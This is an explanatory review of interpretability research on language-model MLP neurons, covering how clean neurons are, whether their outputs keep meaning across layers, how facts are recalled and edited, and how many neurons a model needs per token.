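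In the remaining and most demanding test, the researchers switch a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions slightly worse. A judge then uses the description to guess the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers substitute these guesses for the real values. The guesses reversed 73% of the reversible damage. For example, if 0.008 of the increase in loss were reversible, the guesses would reverse about 0.006 of it. This test gives more weight to mistakes that hurt the model's predictions, whereas OpenAI's 2023 score measured only how well simulated activations tracked real ones.

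The 95% overstates how precise the descriptions are, because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "legal writing" would separate a neuron's passages from random ones even if the neuron responded only to bankruptcy law. The figure is also misleading for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fired, then in 1,000 passages the judge would usually find the real one but also wrongly flag about 50 others.

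A good description can name more than one thing. For example, "Fires on Colorado and sometimes on tornadoes" could do well on all three tests. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim only that a short description captures a neuron's important firings, which is weaker than claiming that each neuron has one meaning. The weaker claim may be enough for many purposes.

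### How far down to count

Both Goodfire studies give most weight to strong activations, which has a large effect on the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this effect in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with a sorting test, in which Claude has to distinguish between passages that activate different units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the very top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse than transcoder features when the passages came from the whole range.

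This helps explain why researchers reached such different conclusions in 2023 and 2026. Bricken and colleagues, whose rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, deliberately sampled from the whole range of activations. But they also studied a tiny one-layer model, so sampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Cammarata thinks a neuron's weaker activations are mostly responses to related things. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when considering only strong activations.

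*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that when a Llama model read news articles, the same neuron's activations tended to fall in different ranges for different topics, with limited overlap for the neurons most relevant to those topics. A neuron with activations around 4 on science stories and around 1 on business stories would count as a science neuron with a cutoff of 2, but as polysemantic with a cutoff of 0.5.

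Whether the business stories matter depends on how the model uses weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which is a good reason to prioritize strong ones. But that figure is an average over the text they used, so a weak activation could still matter in an unusual situation.

### What counts as one concept, and who decides

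Shabalin and Piotrowski also took 50 random neurons from the same Gemma layer and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each neuron's firings into up to 16 groups. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten passages from each of two groups and asked it to assign a new passage to one of them. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This result is compatible with 90% of poles having one main job. K-means makes as many groups as you ask for, whether or not the data has natural divisions, and groups that are easy to tell apart can still be related, as passages about Trump and passages about MAGA hats would be. The result shows that a neuron's firings come in recognizable varieties, but it doesn't show how different those varieties are.

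Some neurons look mixed on almost any definition. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes neuron 2941 in layer 5 of a Llama model, whose firings form three clusters, one of them made up of irregular character strings unlike ordinary words. But this neuron is in an early layer, and we can't tell from one chosen example how common such neurons are.

Whether two meanings are related is partly a matter of judgment, and an AI model now usually makes that judgment. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), a study of an image model, notes that whether two groups count as distinct depends on the concepts of the language model judging them. Its ranking of neurons from most to least polysemantic also changed with the number of top examples it used. Cammarata likewise says that the 90% figure would change depending on whether one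 groups together, for example, closely related idioms in two languages.

A judge can overstate how often a neuron's meanings are unrelated. Cammarata's tool, which looked only at the preceding text, reported "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron, but on inspection the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. A judge can also understate it, because a capable language model can find a connection between almost any two topics. Human ratings on a large sample would help show how accurate the judges are, but Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labeling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

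### The choice of text

The oldest warning that a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the text collection comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the sentences that most activated each unit. Unit 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, and to historical events or sentences beginning with a date in text from Wikipedia. In novels, its top sentences were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each reading looked convincing within its own collection, but units had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four.

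As a control, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 units, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Nobody would expect random directions to mean anything, so a clear theme in a unit's top ten examples was no evidence that the unit was special.

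Shone and Dunlap cite this study for the complaint that explanations change with the dataset. However, the study's "neurons" are single coordinates of BERT's final-layer output, comparable to individual numbers in the residual stream, so its finding of 2.5 patterns per unit is weak evidence about MLP neurons. The study's control applies much better to MLP neurons, because it concerns how readily people see themes in top examples.

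Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, extend the warning from random directions to random networks. Several standard interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of an untrained network. A percentage of clean neurons is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure gives for a meaningless case, such as an untrained network. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes.

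*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, recommends testing a description on text that wasn't used to produce it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, makes a similar demand of the Goodfire studies. Interpretability is supposed to warn us about behavior that nobody has seen yet, so the essay asks what text the results came from and how well the methods work on stranger material. It suggests testing them on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, "glitch" tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

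Tigges and colleagues partly answer this with text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in their corpus, since it shows that their descriptions of those neurons held beyond the examples they were based on. But this test confirms meanings the researchers already know about and can't find ones they have missed. If a meaning accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's firings, a random sample of 100 firings will miss it about 90% of the time. If it appears only in jailbreaks, a sample of ordinary web text may miss it, however large the sample is.

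The model itself can also limit which tokens a neuron processes. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, most neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts, so an expert's neurons never process most of the text. inneratom-ai found that these neurons look unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means, and the neurons still looked nearly as selective.

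Much of the neurons' apparent cleanness in those two models comes from the router's sorting rather than from the neurons themselves. The router is part of the model, so a researcher who studies the neurons as the model uses them still benefits from the sorting. Sorting may explain less of the cleanness in the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. inneratom-ai has not run the check on that model.

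## Interventions on single neurons: meaning across layers and the recall of facts

A count of clean neurons describes what neurons respond to or what their output vectors resemble, but it can't show whether the rest of the model uses them that way. To test that, researchers have to intervene by changing one thing inside the model, leaving everything else alone, and checking what happens. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether an output vector keeps its meaning, and they switched neurons off to find out which ones a model needs to get a fact right.

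*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares two inputs, includes a small intervention on a single neuron. The researchers change one input, which alters neurons throughout the model, then reset one layer-14 neuron to its original value and measure how far neurons in layer 15 shift in response. If a layer-15 neuron shifts, the layer-14 neuron affects it. Correlation alone couldn't show this, because two neurons might rise and fall together only because both depend on an earlier neuron.

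An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret. If either of two neurons is enough for a task, switching off just one changes nothing, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Evidence that representations change with depth

Much of the evidence that representations change between layers comes from failures of the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to a vector from an earlier layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for the models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often gave the token the model had just received, rather than a plausible next one, in more than half the layers. They blamed such problems partly on "representational drift", meaning that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

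They also compared the residual stream across the layers of another model, Pythia 12B, using its covariance, a measure of how the numbers in the stream rise and fall together. Layers that were further apart had less similar covariances. Two unusually large dimensions, which first appear at layer 4, obscured this pattern until they were removed.

The tuned lens was their fix. For each layer ℓ it learns a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ, and then applies the logit lens to

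A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the stream at that layer. The constant makes up for anything the later layers add to every token regardless of context, and the matrix makes up for changes in direction. Only the matrix matters for whether "spider" has the same direction in two layers. Some of the logit lens's failures may therefore have nothing to do with changing representations. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, for instance, the lens systematically favored some tokens over others until the very end of the model, which is the kind of error a missing constant could cause.

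The covariance result could also reflect a change in what the stream contains rather than in how the model represents it. If early layers mostly carry information about grammar and later ones mostly carry topics, the numbers that rise and fall together will differ between layers even if the direction for each topic never changes.

Shone and Dunlap cite Lindsey and colleagues (2024), Balcells and colleagues (2024) and Lawson and colleagues (2025) for the same objection. All three later works study how learned features behave across layers. Lawson and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on every layer at once and found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token. This finding has the same ambiguity, because a feature that disappears after layer 12 may be gone, or the model may now represent it in a direction that the autoencoder counts as a different feature.

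In *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, Henry (2026), an independent researcher, tracked the directions for 17 concepts, such as negation and deception, and reports that they rotate while the model is forming the concept and then settle. In 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept, removing the settled direction did more damage than removing the direction at the layer where the concept was easiest to detect. For negation in GPT-2 XL, removing the settled direction left 31% of the original separation between negated and ordinary text, compared with 59% for the earlier direction.

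The difference may arise partly because the settled direction occurs later in the model, which leaves fewer layers to rebuild what the researcher removed. The advantage varied by architecture, and in Gemma models the settled direction did better only 44% of the time.

Belrose and colleagues also ran a test that is more relevant to neurons. They applied the translation they had trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to the other layers. If each layer represented things in its own way, the predictions should have become much worse. The penalties were quite low overall, especially between nearby layers. So the oldest of the four papers that Shone and Dunlap cite as evidence that representations change also contains evidence that the changes are fairly small.

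### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

A translation for the whole stream may work on several layers because most of the stream's contents carry over from earlier layers. Moving one neuron's output is a more specific test. An experimenter can leave out what a neuron adds at its own layer, add the same vector after a different layer, and let the model finish. If the vector means the same thing in both places, the effect on the output should be similar.

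Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model's layers. In their companion post, they describe neurons as writing in an "approximately fixed basis". If that is right, researchers can directly compare the output vectors of neurons in different layers. For example, they could search a whole model for neurons that add "John" without first working out how each layer represents "John".

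It would be a mistake to count a move as successful just because the model still gives the same answer, since the model would usually give the same answer with the neuron switched off. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that "Paris" leads its nearest rival by 5 logits, which are the scores a model turns into probabilities. With one neuron off, the lead is 4.8. With the neuron's output moved ten layers later, it is 4.98. The share of the neuron's effect that survived the move is

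(4.98 − 4.8) / (5 − 4.8) = 0.9

or 90%. The model answers "Paris" in all three cases, so the answer alone would tell you nothing. Random vectors of the same length make a useful control, because any large enough push might change the output, and so do the output vectors of unrelated neurons.

A fair test also has to account for the stream's growth with depth. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory of LLMs* (2026) applied one projection to states from six layers, but first discarded the states' lengths because this growth puts the layers on different scales. Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length 1 where the stream has length 10, and an experimenter moves the vector to a layer where the stream has length 50. The vector is now 2% as long as the stream instead of 10%. Transformer blocks typically rescale the stream before working on it, so the vector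 will have a weaker effect on them even if its meaning is unchanged.

Adding a vector at a later layer can also change its effect on the output even if its meaning stays the same. In a prompt about the capital of Germany, a neuron might add something useful at the word "Germany", and attention in the middle layers might then carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. If the experimenter adds the vector after those layers, attention can no longer carry it there. Comparing the vector's J-lens word lists at the two layers avoids much of this problem, but word lists are a looser measure and can't show that the model uses the vector.

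### Why a roughly fixed basis is plausible

Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that one of them adds stays there unless later layers cancel it. To switch to a new way of representing "spider" halfway through, the model would have to cancel the old vector and add a new one, and do the same for thousands of other concepts. It could learn to do that, but there is no obvious benefit.

There is no such reason for separately trained models to use the same directions. To transfer vectors from one language model to another, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Plato's Key*) first had to fit a rotation and a change of scale between the two models. More flexible mappings rarely worked better, so the models seem to arrange facts in much the same way but along different axes.

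However, the residual stream's axes may not be completely arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar patterns of response recur along individual coordinates of the stream in independently trained models. This is surprising because no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, as one does on each neuron. One suggested explanation is that a coordinate gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so responds to the same things they do. Nobody has tested this yet, but it would mean the neurons help set the stream's axes.

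Other evidence suggests that any exceptions to "most layers" may be at the two ends of the model. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of J-lens directions between every pair of layers and found that the layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block, and a small block at the end. Within a block, words whose directions are close together in one layer tend to have directions that are close together in the others.

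The measure ignores rotation, so it shows whether "spider" is about as close to "web" in layer 15 as in layer 20, but not whether "spider" points the same way in both. A difference between blocks, however, means that more than a rotation has changed. A neuron's output is therefore less likely to keep its meaning when moved from the middle of the model to the first few layers than when moved within the middle. The finding for the early block is uncertain, because the J-lens may not work there.

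Where the exceptions fall may also depend on the model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) interprets neuron weights by comparing them with the vocabulary. The paper uses layers 18 and 22 of a Llama model, where the stream is most closely aligned with the output vocabulary, but in Gemma it could use a layer as early as the fourth. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end, so the early stream already has much in common with the output.

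### Why the J-lens has a separate matrix for each layer

The finding that layers share a basis conflicts less than it seems to with the J-lens needing a different matrix for each layer, because the two findings compare different things. They seem to conflict partly because Gurnee and colleagues present the lens as a correction for changes in representation between layers.

The final stream is the stream at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add. A small change δ at layer ℓ therefore affects the final stream at the same position by

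δ + R_ℓ δ

where R_ℓ is a matrix that describes how the later layers react to the change. The first term is the vector itself, carried along unchanged. The logit lens keeps only this term. The J-lens includes the reaction, along with the effects on later positions, which reach them only through attention. So the J-lens matrix can differ greatly from the identity without any layer having its own way of representing things. It only takes later layers that react strongly.

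In the earlier example, the stream holds two numbers, the first standing for "Paris" in the output and the second for "John", and a neuron adds (5.7, 0). Suppose that layer 30 of a 32-layer model swaps the two numbers and no other layer changes them. If the neuron adds its vector at layer 10 or layer 20, the model ends up with (0, 5.7), which promotes "John". The vector therefore means "John" at every layer before the swap, which is most of the model, but the logit lens gives "Paris" at all of those layers. The J-lens fits a separate matrix to each layer, and nearly all of these matrices are the same.

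Shone and Dunlap test whether a vector has the same effect at layers 10 and 20, whereas the logit lens depends on layer 10 matching the output. A vector can have the same effect at both layers even when layer 10 doesn't match the output.

Real models probably change more gradually. If a concept's direction turned by 2 degrees per layer, always the same way, it would turn 20 degrees over ten layers and 60 degrees over thirty. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, would be 0.94 after ten layers and 0.5 after thirty. Whether 0.5 counts as "roughly the same" depends on the comparison. It is far below 1, but two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, would typically have a similarity of about 0.016. A neuron's output could match the original direction much better than a random vector would and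 still have lost half its effect along that direction.

The same direction may also have different functions at different depths. In one example task, Gurnee and colleagues found that a model needed a concept's J-lens direction in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept. Naming the concept required the direction in later layers but not in earlier ones. The direction's word list would be the same in both cases, so a fixed meaning in Shone and Dunlap's sense does not guarantee that the model uses the direction the same way in every layer.

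### Why one neuron rarely changes a fact

Shone and Dunlap cite two earlier works for the observation that fact recall is spread over many neurons. Nanda and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found that several separate mechanisms each favor the right answer and that their contributions add up.

A model that adds up many small contributions is very hard to disrupt. In the invented example above, "Paris" leads by 5 logits. Suppose many neurons each add 0.2 to that lead. Switching off one leaves a lead of 4.8, and if only two tokens are in contention, the probability of "Paris" falls from 99.3% to 99.2%. Switching off ten leaves a lead of 3 and a probability of 95%, and erasing the lead entirely requires switching off 25.

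The number of neurons needed to make a model err therefore depends partly on the model's confidence. If "Paris" had led by only 1 logit, five neurons would have been enough, though each would contribute as much as before. So measuring how far each neuron moves the lead is more informative than waiting for a wrong answer.

Contributions can be small and spread out but still make sense. In another invented example, two groups of neurons affect the scores of three cities when a model completes "The capital of France is".

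| Group of neurons | Paris | Lyon | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| French places | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Capital cities | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The sum of the two groups gives the right answer, though neither group contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Each group's label is accurate and can be used to predict what goes wrong without that group. Without the "French places" neurons, Berlin ties with Paris, so the model might name the capital of another country. Without the "capital cities" neurons, Lyon ties with Paris, so it might name another French city.

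Shone and Dunlap report something like this in real models. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that models recall facts through several interpretable paths, and that facts are distributed but still readable.

That is less impressive if the researcher picked the neurons that most increase the score of "Paris". Many of them will have "Paris" at the top of their word lists, because the selection and the list measure much the same thing. A harder test would give a judge the labels without the question and ask which fact the neurons came from. Predicting the type of error, as in the table, would be harder still, because the labels would have to describe what each neuron contributes and not just its general topic.

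A neuron can also be "related" to a fact without distinguishing the correct answer from similar ones. For example, a neuron that promotes every European city is related to the fact about Paris, but it raises London as much as Paris. An accurate explanation of the answer has to identify the neurons that favor Paris over other cities, and these may be a small share of the neurons with sensible labels.

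### Following one fact from the prompt to the answer

Cheng and colleagues trace a fact through a model, though they change whole vectors instead of individual neurons. They describe recall as a lookup with a key and a value. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the early and middle layers build a vector at the word "Germany" that serves as the key. Later layers use this key to retrieve the value, "Berlin", from the model's weights, and the model gives it as the answer.

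To test this account, Cheng and colleagues replace only the key. They run the model on a prompt about France, take the vector at "France" from one layer, and substitute it for the vector at "Germany" in a prompt about Germany. If the account is right, the later layers should now retrieve "Paris". Those layers still have to do the lookup, because the inserted vector comes from the country's name, before the end of the prompt.

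The experiment covered 12 language models and 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, using only facts that the models already got right. When the replacement came from the same model, the answer changed to the one for the new subject in 55% of cases (the median across 20 pairings of models). When it came from a different model, after rotation and rescaling, the answer changed this way in 41% of cases. Controls that used random or shuffled rotations reached at most 2.2%.

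A fact can be spread over many neurons and still pass largely through one position at one layer. Switching off one neuron usually does nothing, but replacing one vector at one layer changes the answer more often than not. That vector is the sum of everything that attention and neurons have added at that position so far, so it combines the contributions of many neurons.

The 45% of cases that failed are consistent with Shone and Dunlap's report that there are several paths. For example, attention may have copied information about Germany to later words before the swap, so that the model has "Germany" from one source and "France" from another. But it may also be that the new vector didn't fit the sentence, or that the swap was at the wrong layer for that fact, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

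Some evidence suggests that recall also depends on concepts other than the answer. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but kept the directions for any word the model was about to say. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet's score fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, its score barely changed. Producing a fact from memory seems to require related concepts that one can put into words, while recognizing it in a list of options mostly does not.

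This supports the idea that the model uses the related concepts to find the answer, rather than the concepts being side effects of having found it. It doesn't show which neurons supply them. Arora and colleagues come closer to showing this with a method that traces circuits of neurons from end to end.

### Where adding up stops working

The invented examples assume that each neuron's effect does not depend on the other neurons. This is roughly true at the last step, where scores are nearly a sum of contributions, but it may fail earlier. Gurnee and colleagues fed Claude blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the model's internal state changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly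 at some threshold.

A neuron that pushes the early layers slightly towards "France" could therefore change the answer in one prompt but not in another, depending on how close the model is to the threshold. Adding up the effects of neurons switched off one at a time would miss this. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that together produced an unrelated behavior, and likewise warns against assuming that a sum of vectors represents the sum of their concepts. The safest check is to switch off the whole group at once and compare the result with the sum of the individual effects.

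The claim that facts are distributed but readable seems reasonable if "readable" means that most of the neurons involved have sensible labels. It is less secure if a researcher is supposed to be able to work out the model's answer from those labels, because that would also require knowing how strongly each neuron fires, which rival answers it promotes, and whether the model combines the contributions by simple addition.

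### Editing or deleting a fact

Readable neurons help an editor see where to look, but they don't make it easy to isolate a single fact. For example, switching off the "John" neuron to weaken the fact about the password cracker would also weaken the fact about the Gospel.

The damage this does depends on how many neurons the two facts share. If one fact relies on 25 neurons that each add 0.2 logits, and a second fact shares three of them, switching off all 25 lowers the second fact's lead by 0.6 logits. If the second fact shares 20, its lead falls by 4 logits. An edit may therefore leave most of a model's knowledge intact but badly damage closely related facts, and a test of general knowledge could miss the damage.

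*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the more precise change of altering what a neuron adds instead of switching it off. In the earlier example of a neuron that adds both "violin" and "tax", setting the activation to zero removes both, while replacing its output vector with one that contains only "violin" removes only "tax". The neuron still fires exactly as before for the same input.

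This is most useful for neurons that add two unrelated things at once, which Shone and Dunlap found to be rare. It wouldn't help much with the "John" neuron, which adds the same word for both facts. Removing "John" from its output vector would affect recall of both the password cracker and the apostle, because the edit applies wherever the neuron fires. To separate the two, an editor would have to change what makes the neuron fire, or find other neurons that help recall only one of the facts.

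A group of neurons can also be treated as the unit. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) defines a feature as a weighted combination of a small share of a layer's neurons. Multiplying the weights by the layer's output matrix gives the direction that the group adds to the stream, and multiplying them by its input matrix gives the direction that most activates the group. Such groups suit facts that depend on many neurons. The method also edits the model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, which editing neurons alone would leave unchanged.

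A wrong answer after a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact is gone, and the same problem affects unlearning. Cheng and colleagues studied "dark memories", facts that a model stores but fails to recall. When they inserted a rotated vector from another model at the subject's name, the model gave the right answer for 18% of these facts. Its later layers could still retrieve them once they had a better key. An edit that only spoiled the key would likewise leave the fact in the weights, and the model would answer wrongly until it received a good key.

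## Switching off most neurons: how many a model needs

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Other groups instead switch off most of a model's neurons at once and check whether the remaining ones are enough for the task. The number needed matters because a researcher can look at a few dozen neurons for each token, but could not read through hundreds of thousands, even if they were all perfectly labeled.

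### Keeping only the strongest activations

On each token, the researchers rank the neurons within each layer by the absolute value of their activations, keep the strongest ones, and set the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has five neurons with activations of 5.7, −3.1, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. If the researchers keep two, the layer adds only 5.7w₁ − 3.1w₂ to the residual stream. They choose again at the next token, where the neuron that had 0.4 might be the strongest. Finally, they measure how much the model's loss rises on ordinary text.

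Tigges and colleagues switched off most neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the strongest 320, which removes 92.2% of the activations, raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the right token about 6% less probability, such as 47% instead of 50%.

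Switching off neurons may do more damage on some tasks than on ordinary text. Reasoning is at particular risk because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning with what they call "double-negative activations". The name presumably refers to cases where both factors in a gated neuron's formula are negative, which makes the activation positive but usually small. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations would discard most of these. If that reading is right, reasoning depends partly on many weak activations, so the strong ones, which are easiest to describe, don't fully explain it.

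Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a rule that lets the number of neurons vary. They keep just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen fraction of the total size of all activations. In the five-neuron example, the sizes add up to 9.5, so at a fraction of 90% the kept activations must total at least 8.55, which the two strongest neurons do. They then find the largest share of activations they can remove while the model keeps 99% of its benchmark accuracy.

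Larger models in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families generally tolerated the removal of more neuron activations, but the amount depended heavily on the task. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by refining a whole passage in parallel, could lose 83% of its activations on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but only 51% on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B held up slightly better than the ordinary version on math problems but did worse on a test of general knowledge. On the knowledge test, removing activations tended to make its answers longer, until they ran past the length limit. Measuring loss on web text would not reveal these differences between tasks or the longer answers.

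Removing too many neurons also breaks the model, though a simple correction can partly repair it. In Gemma 3 4B, pruned layers matched the original model's predictions poorly until Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to adjust the output.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from a single model. In a reply to their study and to Cammarata's essay, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each one, inneratom-ai capped the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep.

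In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token, added up over all layers, rose in every family:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100x | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5x |
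| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23x | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1x |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7x | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3x |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4x | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4x |

Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the total number of neurons grows from about 37,000 to about 1.3 million, a factor of 36, while the share needed falls by a factor of about 1.8. The number needed therefore rises roughly twentyfold, as the table shows. The larger model is sparser because it needs a smaller share of its neurons on each token, but it still has far more neurons to explain.

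The share of neurons a model needs matters if you want to make the model faster by skipping idle neurons, or to know how selective neurons are. I'd argue the number of neurons matters much more to someone who has to read them. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 39 hours to read the neurons behind one token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and 33 days without sleep in the largest. An AI reader could manage one token in the largest model, reading about 5.7 million tokens of labels if each neuron's description were 20 tokens long. But an answer of 1,000 tokens would require reading 5.7 billion, and the labels still wouldn't show how the neurons combine.

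inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once inneratom-ai counts its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of the neurons active on a token. That fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 0.18. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, the model needed only 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. So 7.8% is too low as a description of the whole model, but the rule that produced the 18% also kept some neurons that the model could do without.

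All these counts probably overstate the minimum, because the most strongly activated neurons aren't always the most important. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a long output vector can add more to the stream than one with an activation of 5 and a short vector. The test also requires the model to predict everything about as well as before, including punctuation, spelling and topic. A researcher usually wants to explain one thing, and that may take far fewer neurons.

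### The neurons behind one choice

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a model's verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as m, the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one.

Switching off each of Llama's neurons in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. A gradient gives a quicker estimate, because it shows how much m would change for each unit of change in a neuron's activation. The neuron's score is

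(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a is its activation on the sentence and a′ is its activation on the same sentence with a singular subject. If a neuron has an activation of 3 for "secretaries" and 1 for "secretary", and the gradient is 0.2, it gets credit for 0.4 of the preference.

This estimate can be badly off, because a gradient describes only small changes and the model's response can be far from linear between a′ and a. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which took ten backward passes through the model, and the results were still noisy. They got better results from relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass.

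RelP fixes the nonlinear parts of the calculation at their values for this sentence: the attention weights, the number that normalization divides by, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. The rest is mostly addition and multiplication by constants, for which a gradient is exact. A gated neuron still multiplies two varying numbers, and the ordinary calculation would give each of them full credit for the product. RelP halves the gradient there, so the credit for the two numbers adds up to the product.

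The simplified model only supplies the ranking. To test a circuit, meaning a set of neurons that together might produce the behavior, Arora and colleagues went back to the original model. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons)

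where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If those three values of m were 3.8, 0 and 4, faithfulness would be 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving everything else alone. If the preference survives that, the model has another way to get the verb right and the circuit is incomplete.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. (A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice.) Circuits made from the entries of the MLP block's output vector needed roughly 100 times as many units. Earlier comparisons often made neurons look worse than they were by using those entries as the "neuron" baseline, even though no nonlinear function acts on them individually.

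These 100 neurons aren't directly comparable to inneratom-ai's 286,000, because the two experiments remove different things. Setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever all the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The 100 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, but they couldn't produce the sentence on their own.

Circuits for subject-verb agreement can be smaller still. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry the main agreement signal in Pythia-1B, which has about 131,000 neurons. The neurons act at the subject, such as "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet", and the attention head carries the information to the position just before the verb. The same circuit worked for other sentence structures and for sentences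 from Wikipedia.

Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1B reliably chose the right verb after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, using a diffuse set of neurons. After that, its accuracy barely changed, but the circuit shrank and moved. Two attention heads carried the signal early on, and a third took over later, fed by many of the same neurons. A map of the circuit made early in training would therefore be outdated for the final model, and researchers couldn't tell from the model's answers.

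Ordinary training may also leave circuits larger than necessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections. These models' circuits for specific tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in a conventional model that predicted text equally well.

### From Dallas to Austin

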